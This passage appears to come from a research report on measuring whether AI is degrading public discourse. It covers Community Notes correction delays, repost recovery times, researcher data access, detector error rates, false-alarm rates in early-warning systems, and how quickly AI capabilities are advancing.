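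Conversely, extreme views can be easy to reverse in an individual but hard to reverse in a society, as Macy and colleagues' equations show. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0 again, and one person with extreme views on every issue joins 99 moderates. The issue distance is 0.5, so the extremist moves closer in 88% of meetings and soon becomes a moderate too. But if half the group starts at one extreme and half at the other, the issue distance between the camps is 1 and P is 5%, so they stay apart. An experiment on individuals in the moderate group would show that extreme views are easy to reverse, even though the same people could stay divided if they started in two opposing camps.

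Feed experiments are limited because they change what a few thousand people see and leave everyone else's feed alone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the 2020 study could not capture how ranking changes what people post. If a politician learns that insults get more attention and posts more of them, even people with a chronological feed see more insults, because turning ranking off for one user does not change the politician's incentives.

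A platform that changes its ranking for everyone avoids this problem but leaves no untreated group. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. Meta reduced the reach of news on Facebook from 2021, and reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations fell by 78%, while reactions to pages about sport, shopping and entertainment rose. Around the time Meta ended the policy in January 2025, average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193, about three quarters of their level in the two years before the 2020 election campaign.

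Low- and medium-quality outlets gained in the recovery, but the highest-quality ones did not. This might mean that the old mix of news does not return by itself, but the data end in February 2025, weeks after the change and during the contentious start of a new presidency. Reactions also indicate how many people saw the news rather than what they came to believe.

### What a few weeks can rule out

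The 2020 experiments lasted a few months, which the researchers acknowledged was too short to assess long-term effects (Fortune, 2023). Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 standard deviations a year. At that pace, it rises by 0.003 in six weeks, which is roughly when the 2020 study surveyed its participants. This is a tenth of the smallest effect the study could detect. Even if the feed had caused the entire national rise by acting steadily on each person, the study could therefore have produced a null result.

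A slow recovery would be just as hard to detect. Suppose that X's algorithm had shifted its regular users' opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, and that half of this effect disappears in the first year after they turn it off. After seven weeks, their opinions would have moved back by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. Assuming the same initial shift, the results rule out a half-life shorter than about four months, but they do not distinguish an effect that fades over several years from a permanent one.

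### Whether polarisation and trust have recovered before

The case for recovery rests on longer historical records. Across a dozen countries with surveys going back decades, affective polarisation rose in some and fell in others. Trust can also return. Americans' trust in their federal government fell during the 1970s, partly recovered in the 1980s, and rose sharply after the attacks of September 2001. Macy and colleagues themselves contrast recent divisions with how Americans united during the Great Depression and the Second World War.

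However, that surge of trust after 2001 faded within a few years. American affective polarisation rose for four decades, through a financial crisis and into a pandemic in which wearing a mask became a sign of party loyalty. Macy and colleagues also cite the break-up of Czechoslovakia in 1993 as a division that was never reversed.

Neither set of cases shows whether polarisation has hysteresis. Countries where polarisation fell may never have crossed a threshold. In the United States, many suspected causes, such as partisan cable news, are still present, so we would expect polarisation to continue even if it were fully reversible. The most informative case would be a country where a known cause of polarisation had clearly weakened and researchers had tracked hostility for long enough to see whether it weakened too.

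## Which indicators platform data can supply

Surveys measure hostility and trust a few times a year at most, which is too rarely to show how quickly a society recovers from a single false claim. Platforms record the time of every post, repost and edit, so their data could show this if researchers can get it and the platform has not changed too much over the period studied.

| Indicator | What to compute | Data and time resolution | Who can get the data | What else would move it |
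|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and autocorrelation | Both statistics for a detrended topic or sentiment series | Posts, hourly or daily | Paying customers and approved researchers | Holidays, news, number of posts |
| Correction delay | Time from a false post to a public correction; share corrected within a day | Community Notes files, weekly | Anyone | Rule changes, number of volunteers |
| Recovery time after correction | How long reposting takes to die down | Repost counts, hourly | Paying customers and approved researchers | Feed ranking, deleted posts |
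| Differences across communities | Variance of each community's departure from its own baseline | Forums or Wikipedia editions, monthly | Anyone for Wikipedia; restricted for most forums | Communities drifting apart for other reasons |
| Diversity | Effective number of topics, sources or phrasings | Posts and cited links, monthly | Anyone for Wikipedia and Community Notes | One dominant news story, a few very active users |
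| Contribution to archives | New questions, edits and returning contributors | Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, daily | Anyone | People moving to private chats |
| Share of machine-written text | Share that a detector flags, corrected for its errors | Any collection of text, monthly | Anyone who has the text | New AI models, shorter texts |

The effective number of sources is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. Ten sources with equal shares give 10, but if one source has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the effective number is only 1.2. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) includes four years of data on which websites the writers of corrections cited, so anyone could compute this measure for those citations.

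Recovery time is the most promising of these indicators because it measures recovery directly, while variance and autocorrelation are only indirect signs of it. In public discourse, the disturbances are false claims, and recovery time can be measured from the date of a correction.

### Timing the recovery from a false post

Community Notes is X's system for letting volunteers attach corrections to posts. Any enrolled user can propose a note, but X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the history of each note's status. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that the data release of 1 October 2026 contained 3,133,544 notes and about 235 million ratings.

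The files are enough to compute the correction delay, even for a post that no longer exists. Each note carries the ID number of the post it corrects, and that number encodes when the user posted. The status history shows when the note first became "Helpful", and the delay is the difference between the two times.

Delays should be measured from the post, because measuring from the note omits the wait for someone to write one, which can be longer than the wait for a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes that reached Helpful status did so a median of 6.2 hours after they were written. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the note received a verdict.

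A median delay also leaves out every post that never received a correction. In the same health data, 87.9% of notes never got enough votes for a verdict. If volunteers corrected half as many posts but took just as long over each, the median delay would not change. A safer measure is the share of posts with a proposed note that had a note displayed within 24 hours. It also avoids a bias at the end of the series, where recent delays look short because slow corrections have not happened yet.

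The delay measures how fast volunteers respond, but not how fast reposts of the false claim decline afterwards. That requires repost counts, which are not in the public files. A researcher could define recovery time as the number of hours after the note until reposts per hour fall to a quarter of their rate just before the note.

Posts fade without any correction, however. Suppose that reposts per hour fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the post's age, as attention to news roughly does. If the note appears at age a, then

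- without any effect from the note, the rate reaches a quarter at age 4a, so recovery takes 3a
- if the note immediately halves reposting, the rate reaches a quarter at age 2a, so recovery takes a

Suppose a post from 9 a.m. on Monday receives a note at 9 p.m., when users are reposting it 40 times an hour. If the rate falls to 10 an hour by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, recovery took 12 hours. Had the note appeared after 24 hours and worked just as well, recovery would have taken 24. Raw recovery times would therefore rise whenever volunteers became slower, even if readers responded to corrections as before. Dividing the recovery time by the post's age when the note appeared removes this effect. The ratio is 1 in both cases and would be 3 if notes did nothing. The number to track is the median of this ratio across a month's posts.

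The assumption that a note halves reposting is close to the best estimate, a 46.1% reduction over the 48 hours after a note appears. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reached this estimate by following 40,078 posts with proposed notes in spring 2023, recording their repost counts every five minutes for three weeks. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The study compared each of these with a comparison built from posts that had spread in the same way but never got a displayed note.

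The average post with a note ended that period with 1,975 reposts, compared with an estimated 2,234 if it had received none. Those figures imply that about 1,670 of the reposts, or 85%, came before the note appeared. Notes that appeared within about 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours cut them by only 0.1%.

Other estimates vary. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) estimated an average reduction in spread of 62.0% in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites another analysis by the same team that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. A change of method could therefore move the indicator more than a real change in the public would, so anyone monitoring it should settle on a method before starting.

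Deleted posts are another source of bias. Chuai and colleagues found that a note roughly doubled the odds that users deleted a misleading post. Deletion is the fastest form of recovery, but researchers who collect repost histories later will miss it because those posts are gone.

A claim can also last longer than the post that made it. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, for 340 claims that had received notes on X. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 posts, and 438 of those posts appeared after X users had rated a correction helpful. Because the search covered only two weeks, it could not show when the claims disappeared. Measuring that would require matching posts by meaning, which is hard even for people. The study's two annotators agreed on 93% of pairs, but most pairs were obvious mismatches, and their agreement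 beyond chance was only moderate.

Less reposting also doesn't prove that people have stopped believing a claim. They may only be less willing to endorse it in public, as Slaughter and colleagues note. The measure misses the opposite error, in which people reject something true. Wack and Warren studied posts that X users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. X does not display notes that confirm a post, so Community Notes data can't show how long unfounded doubt lasts.

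### How many events a usable estimate needs

Correction delays vary widely, so estimating the typical delay reliably takes many notes. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, the mean time from writing a note to its reaching Helpful status was 21.7 hours, 3.5 times the median. If the delays follow a lognormal distribution, their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1.6. Estimating the typical delay to within 10%, with 95% confidence, then takes about 1,060 notes.

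X now supplies enough data. Arora and colleagues counted 1,860 pairs of posts and helpful notes from one week in May 2026. When Slaughter and colleagues collected their data in 2023, there were about 470 a week, enough for a margin of error of about 15%. The true margins are wider because many notes respond to the same story. About a quarter of the English-language pairs repeated a claim already in the set.

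Estimating variance requires a much longer series. For n independent values from a bell curve, the standard error of the variance is a fraction √(2/(n − 1)) of the variance. With a window of 50 values, the margin of error, taken as two standard errors, is about 40%. If lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.8, those 50 values carry only as much information about variance as 11 independent ones, and the margin rises to almost 90%. With weekly data, even a doubling of variance could go unnoticed for a year.

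Measuring recovery time directly requires enough events for each data point, but no rolling window. With a thousand events a month, a slowdown of about 20% could become visible within a few months. Global Tipping Points recommends at least 30 years of data for warnings about food security, but that is partly to establish normal weather. Community Notes has existed since January 2021, and a series starting in late November 2022, after several rule changes, would have about 200 weekly values by October 2026.

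### Comparing communities at one moment

Another way to deal with short records is to compare many communities at once. If recovery is slowing in all of them, random shocks should push them further from their usual state, and a single snapshot might show this.

Permanent differences between communities can mask a rise in fluctuations. Masuda (2026) proves in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* that the expected variance across a network is the sum of two parts, one from permanent differences and one from fluctuations. If permanent differences between forums contribute a variance of 25, and the fluctuations' contribution rises from 1 to 5, the total rises only from 26 to 30.

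In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) solve this by subtracting each member's own baseline, averaged over five early snapshots. In the example, the variance would then rise from about 1.2 to 5.2 (both figures include 0.2 from error in the baseline). They tested the method on four simulated systems and 40 networks. It gave a clearer warning than the variance of a single member measured 200 times, and using a random 20% of members worked almost as well as using all of them.

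The method is attractive for platforms because it doesn't require knowing who influences whom. But it has worked only in simulations, and comparing places within a lake gave little or no warning. It also needs a baseline from before the decline began, which for AI probably means 2022 or earlier. Masuda also shows that a fluctuation that moves every member equally adds nothing to the variance across members. If all of a country's forums became slower to correct errors at the same rate, comparing them might show no change.

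### What breaks a series

A change in the platform can look like an approaching tipping point. Suppose a weekly series fluctuates randomly, and a new rule then raises its level by two standard deviations. In a window with the change in the middle, variance doubles and autocorrelation rises from 0 to about 0.5, even though the series recovers from disturbances as fast as before. If the date of the change is known, subtracting the average of each side from that side's data removes both increases.

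X has changed Community Notes many times. According to Wack and Warren, in March 2022 it stopped assigning a status to notes that confirm a post. It revised the rating form that October and resumed most of those statuses in November. X later began to attach existing notes automatically to other posts with the same image, which shortens delays even if volunteers work no faster. It also lets AI agents submit notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024, which could equally reflect a more divided public or weaker notes.

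*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared as more ratings came in, so a researcher counting corrections has to decide whether to include one that lasted two hours.

X's scoring program is public, so researchers can partly correct for changes in the scoring rules. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran one version of the program on the entire history of notes. Scoring every year by the same rules removes the direct effect of rule changes, but not their effect on how volunteers behaved. Researchers should also keep dated copies of the files, because X removes deleted notes from later releases. According to Birdwatch's *Download data*, an early guide to the files, the status history remains after notes are deleted.

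Feed ranking affects any measure based on reposts. If X showed corrected posts to fewer people, reposts would fall even if readers ignored the corrections. Dividing reposts by views helps separate the effect of ranking from readers' response to the corrections. In the 2023 data, notes reduced later views by 13.5% and reposts by 46.1%, so reposts per view fell by about 38%.

Users leaving can create a trend too. Suppose half of a platform's users stop sharing a false claim after 4 hours and the other half after 12, so the average is 8 hours. If half of the quicker group leaves the platform, the average rises to 9.3 hours, although none of the remaining users takes longer to stop. Following the same accounts over time avoids this problem and limits the influence of newly created bots.

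### How well detectors recognise AI text

Detectors of machine-written text have improved, but their accuracy depends heavily on the product and the text. OpenAI reported that its detector caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and withdrew it in 2023. In 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors. The best commercial one made very few errors of either kind, while a freely available one made many. Their test is little evidence of how well detectors work on text from the models of late 2026, or on posts that a person and a chatbot wrote together.

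For a time series, a constant error rate matters less than a changing one. If p is the true share of AI text, s the share of it that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, then

flagged share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose p stays at 30% and f at 2%, while newer models reduce s from 90% to 60%. The flagged share falls from 28% to 19%, and a researcher who took it at face value would report that AI text was declining. The formula can correct for this only if researchers keep measuring s and f on fresh text from current models, in the same language and at the same length as the posts.

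### Who can get the data in late 2026

Social media data has become harder to get since most of the Twitter studies described earlier. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that X withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, the next year. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, is open to approved researchers, who analyse the posts inside a controlled environment. X and Reddit charge for large-scale access.

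In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two other routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. As *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains, one route requires platforms to give researchers data that is already public, in real time if possible. Researchers who tried it in the first year met inconsistent forms, stalling and poor data. The other route covers non-public data, such as a user's history of recommendations, and a national regulator decides who qualifies. Researchers outside the EU can apply too, but they must study risks within the EU.

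The second route is slow. Goanta and Iamnitchi report in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that they applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, 28 October 2025, and were rejected on 19 February 2026. They had failed five of seven requirements, including proof that they were researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. By 19 May, regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure, lists further steps between approval and the arrival of any data: a formal request to the platform, and possible amendments and mediation.

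The data that platforms supply may not suit this purpose either. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the Act never defines "data" and platforms tend to interpret it as predefined, aggregated datasets. Daily totals would be enough to compute variance, but measuring recovery time requires the history of individual posts.

The Commission has fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the effort to overturn the fine.

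The rules may soon apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to the services under its strictest rules, and they must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The duties of such services include access for researchers (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but it is not yet clear whether this will cover what people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries of how people use their chatbots, but not regular samples of conversations. The conversations in WildChat came from users who agreed to share them. Public questions to Grok are a partial exception, and Wack and Warren collected 47,899 of them from just two months. But people may behave differently when they question a chatbot in private.

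Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, remain the most open sources. Wikipedia releases its full editing history and hourly page views for free. Researchers could use edits that were later reversed to measure how long false statements survive in articles. Stack Exchange still publishes its questions and answers, though since 2024 it has asked people who download them not to train language models on them.

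### Who already watches

Several organisations monitor parts of the information environment. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news audiences every year, including their trust in news. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network, reports each month on the topics its fact-checkers investigated. Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory combines surveys with posts by politicians, news outlets and influencers. The company NewsGuard has repeatedly tested how often chatbots pass on false claims.

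The Reuters Institute's trust figures and the fact-checkers' monthly reports mostly track levels, such as how much people trust the news or how many false claims concern a war, and not how quickly errors disappear. Their records are also short for early-warning statistics. The Reuters Institute has about a dozen annual values, less than half of what a single rolling window needs. The monthly reports provide more points, but their counts depend on how many fact-checkers have funding that month and what they choose to check.

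## How many alarms about public discourse would be false

Nobody has measured how often an alarm about AI-driven decline in public discourse would be false, because there is no confirmed case of such a decline to test an indicator against. Error rates from other social systems give a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect if the same methods worked equally well on public discourse.

### Rare events make most alarms false

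The share of alarms that are true depends on the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the standard formula:

share of alarms that are true = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The table applies the rates that Falmagne and colleagues found for r/place, s = 50% and f = 3.6%, to 100,000 checks.

| Share of checks that precede a transition | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
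|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 3,596 | 1.4% |
| 0.3% (as in r/place) | 150 | 3,589 | 4% |
| 1% | 500 | 3,564 | 12% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 3,240 | 61% |

These numbers are only illustrations. The rates come from a game measured in minutes, with many past transitions to learn from, so an indicator of public discourse would probably do worse.

When transitions are rare, lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than raising sensitivity. At a base rate of 0.1%, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are true from 1.4% to 2.7%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 12%.

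More checks also mean more false alarms. Checking 100 communities weekly means 5,200 checks a year, which would produce about 187 false alarms at a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. Daily checks at the same rate would produce about 1,300, although many of those would be repeated alarms about the same disturbance.

### What conflict forecasters achieve

Forecasters of political violence work with similar base rates, but they have decades of real outcomes to learn from. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) ranks 168 countries by their risk of a new mass killing, defined as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year. About 1.4% of countries have a new mass killing each year. In tests on past data, about two thirds of the countries that had one were ranked in the top 30 beforehand.

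If each country in the top 30 counts as an alarm, the false-positive rate is about 17%, and only about 1 alarm in 20 precedes a mass killing within a year. However, the project estimates a probability for each country rather than making 30 predictions, and it describes the results as a starting point for further research. Even high-ranking countries have fairly low probabilities. India ranked fourth in the December 2025 edition with a 7.5% risk by the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

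Checking such forecasts against new events takes a long time. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports that two of three recent mass killings began in countries ranked in the top 30. Three events are too few to judge the model, because this result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

A system with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that an earlier version of VIEWS, a leading conflict forecasting system, predicted deliberate violence against civilians with an AUC of 0.900. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are true averaged across thresholds, was only 0.138.

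More recently, VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024 and six of the ten for 2023, according to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute behind it. But *The geometry of conflict* (2026) found that active conflicts tend to stay in the same areas, so predicting the deadliest countries is easier than predicting where violence will begin. The same paper explains that a model tuned to minimise its average error will rarely predict a new conflict, because the reward for a correct prediction is too small to justify the risk of being wrong. At a base rate of 0.1%, a model of public discourse that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

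Some false alarms may reflect real danger. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) gives the example of northeastern Nigeria, where the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015 but the long-term risk of conflict remained. Similarly, a community could be close to losing its ability to correct errors but never lose it. This argument is reasonable, but people could use it to excuse any false alarm unless later data show that flagged places fare worse than others.

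### Many indicators and repeated looks

A monitoring programme would probably track several indicators. With 20 independent indicators, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if nothing is wrong. The chance could be higher in practice. With the unreliable trend tests that Gamot and colleagues examined, five independent indicators would raise at least one false alarm about 97% of the time.

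One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two indicators agree. If the indicators were independent and each had r/place's error rates, both would give a false alarm in only 0.13% of checks. The number of false alarms would fall from 187 a year to about 7, and at a base rate of 1%, the share of alarms that are true would rise from 12% to 66%. But sensitivity would fall from 50% to 25%.

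Indicators of public discourse are unlikely to be independent, though. Variance and autocorrelation are often calculated from the same posts, and a change to the platform can affect both. If half of each indicator's false alarms occur at the same time as the other's, requiring both indicators to agree removes half of the false alarms and half of the true ones, so the share of alarms that are true stays at 12%. Combining a measure of correction times with a survey of what people believe would therefore be more useful than combining two statistics from one series.

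Testing the same indicator repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a researcher tests a new, independent batch of data every week at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm within a year is 93%. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the tests share data and the chance is about 32%, but it keeps rising as long as the testing continues. A significance level of 0.1% for each weekly test would keep the yearly chance at about 5% or less, but the tests would miss weaker signals.

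### Fixed thresholds and control communities

A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can easily find one that flags a known decline and little else. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) demonstrates a better procedure on financial data. It sets a target number of false alerts per year for each security (such as a share), chooses the threshold on one set of data, and applies it unchanged to another. It counts alerts for the same security within five days as one.

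| Target false alerts per security per year | Actual false alerts | Rare episodes detected | Median warning, in trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 |

Fixing the threshold in advance kept false alerts fairly close to the target, but even the most permissive setting missed more than half the episodes. For comparison, 187 false alarms a year across 100 communities is about 1.9 per community.

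Communities with less exposure to AI can serve as controls, as similar sites did in the Stack Overflow study. If alarms rise equally in both groups, AI is probably not the cause. Healthy controls would also give an estimate of the false-positive rate, though a rough one unless there are many. If 50 independent healthy controls produced no alarms in a year, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6% per community per year.

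Subtracting a control series from the series of interest removes shared shocks but adds the control's own noise. If the two series are equally variable, subtraction reduces noise only when their correlation is above 0.5.

### What a missed decline costs

The best threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed decline. The example below covers 10,000 checks, 100 of which each precede a different decline, and counts each false alarm as one unit of harm. The strict threshold uses the error rates from r/place, while the rates for the lenient one are invented.

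| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 3.6% | 15% |
| Missed declines | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms | 356 | 1,485 |
| Total cost if a missed decline costs 10 | 856 | 1,685 |
| Total cost if a missed decline costs 100 | 5,356 | 3,485 |

The lenient threshold detects 30 more declines but produces about 1,130 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a missed decline does more harm than about 38 false alarms. If just 10 of the 10,000 checks preceded a decline, that number would rise to about 380.

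Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimated that a forecast could have reduced losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms, because closing a hiking trail does little harm compared with so many deaths. But the estimate is retrospective and assumes that officials would have acted on every alarm.

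Ardid and colleagues could use recorded deaths and lost business to estimate harm. Nobody has a comparable figure for a decline in public discourse, and estimates would vary enormously depending on whether the decline had hysteresis, meaning that it would persist after its cause had gone. If it would reverse instead, missing the early signs would do far less harm.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection. In a simulated epidemic, *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015) tripled the penalty for announcing an outbreak too early. The share of false announcements fell from 21.4% to 5.3%, but the average announcement came 40% later. A slow decline in discourse would leave time to wait, but a sudden increase in AI-written falsehoods might not.

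### A closer look or an intervention

Acting on an alarm makes sense if

(share of alarms that are true) × (loss prevented) > (share that are false) × (cost of a false alarm)

When 12% of alarms are true, responding to them is worthwhile only if the loss prevented by responding to a true alarm is more than about 7 times the loss caused by responding to a false one. When 1.4% are true, it must be more than about 72 times as large. Investigating each alarm could meet even the second condition, because it takes little work. If an analyst needed two days per alarm, 187 false alarms a year would take 374 working days, or less than two full-time jobs.

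A false alarm does much more harm if it leads to an intervention. A government might restrict AI summaries of election news, or a platform might change how it ranks posts for millions of people. Either would needlessly interfere with healthy public debate. Even a mild intervention can do harm. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, a banner warning about the reputation of sources lowered people's average trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. A Google banner saying that results were changing quickly had no effect on trust.

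A second check can make an intervention easier to justify. Suppose analysts check each alarm using different data, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If errors in the two checks are independent, the share of true alarms rises from 12% before the second check to 69% among confirmed alarms, or from 1.4% to 18%. A share of 69% might justify a limited and reversible intervention, but at 18%, more than four in five confirmed alarms would still be false.

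Disease surveillance already screens reports in stages. According to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*, staff at the African Union's public health agency discard duplicates and irrelevant reports, then check the rest with official sources before assessing the risk. For public discourse, the first stage could rule out holidays, bot activity and platform changes as causes of an alarm.

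*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) pooled studies of these networks and estimated that 36% of their alerts were true, with a 95% interval from 14% to 66%. The average is not very informative, because the share of true alerts ranged from about 6% for Ebola reports in Sierra Leone to 95% for a system in Yemen. Laboratory tests can confirm many disease alerts, but there is no equivalent test for a decline in public discourse.

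Follow-up requires enough people. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* counted 916 reports from community surveillance in Ethiopia's Doolo zone. Only 14% of the reports turned out to be real health events, but staff completed follow-up for just 16%, so some of the others may also have been real.

### Trust after false alarms

Evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed. Ardid and colleagues cite research that found this effect for tornado warnings, but other studies found no effect on protective behaviour. Tsunami warning systems have many false alarms, yet people still evacuate. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some driving simulator studies found that drivers responded less to systems with more false alarms, while others found little difference.

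Warnings about public discourse may be more vulnerable to false alarms, because people cannot easily check them and may already distrust the institution issuing them. Global Tipping Points argues that failed predictions of mass famine and peak oil created public mistrust and gave critics an easy way to dismiss other warnings.

How an agency presents an alarm may matter as much as how often its alarms are false. Ardid and colleagues recommend describing volcano alerts as periods of higher risk, like fire-danger ratings, instead of as predictions of an eruption. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, people who expected an alert to prompt a conversation with a clinician tended not to mind false positives. INFORM Warning, from the European Commission's research centre, combines several forecasts of crisis risk into warning levels (JRC,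 2026).

Successful interventions can also damage trust in warnings. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning* notes that when preventive measures stop an outbreak, people may conclude that the warning was wrong. The same could happen if a platform acted on an alarm and discourse stayed healthy. Intervening first in a random half of the flagged communities would show whether the alarms were justified, but would leave the other half unprotected in the meantime.

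## Where the analogy with ecosystems and climate fails

Better thresholds and follow-up checks reduce false alarms, but they cannot detect a decline in discourse that produces no warning signals. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for using slower recovery from shocks to detect a loss of stability: the system passes slowly through a bifurcation, shocks are small and simple, measurements are good and frequent, and the driver changes slowly and in a consistent direction near the threshold. According to the paper, it is often unclear how to check these conditions, even for the climate. Public discourse probably violates at least two of them, because AI changes quickly and news shocks are large.

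### How fast AI changes

The theory behind early-warning signals requires the driver, here AI capability, to hardly change within the rolling window used to calculate them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that doubling rate, the time horizon grows about ninefold within a rolling window of 50 weekly values, or eleven and a half months.

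The doubling time seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3.

AI progress also comes in steps, because companies release models one at a time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of that step is very uncertain. The pace has changed too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

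These figures probably overstate how fast the driver of discourse is changing. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. AI's skill at long software tasks is also a poor measure of its influence on what people believe. People's reliance on AI is closer to the real driver, and habits change more slowly than models. Even among developers, the share using AI tools did not quite double in two years.

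Whether a driver is slow also depends on how fast the system recovers. Successful corrections on X usually appear within a day, so a month contains dozens of recoveries. Trust in a newspaper might take three years to rebuild, during which METR's time horizon would double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold. The slow-driver assumption is therefore reasonable for the parts of discourse that recover quickly, but much harder to defend for trust, skills and institutions, whose loss would matter most.

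### Late warnings when change is fast

If the driver moves too fast, the shift may be rate-induced. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) adds random shocks to the sliding valley described earlier. The valley keeps its shape as it speeds up, slows down and stops after moving a distance of 3. Without shocks, the ball stays in the valley if a speed parameter is below 4/3. At 1.25, small shocks pushed the ball out in about 36% of cases.

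Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the valley was moving fastest, and variance rose noticeably only after that. The system was most likely to tip about 1.5 time units after the fastest movement, so Ritchie and Sieber conclude that the signals can still give some forewarning.

In Ritchie and Sieber's model, the delay between the fastest change and the most likely moment of collapse is short. A small disturbance halves in 0.35 time units, and the delay lasts about four halvings. If disturbances in discourse took a month to halve, the delay would be roughly four months. Ritchie and Sieber also calculated the statistics at each moment across all the paths the system could have taken. A researcher with only one path has to calculate them over a rolling window, which would still contain mostly data from before the change.

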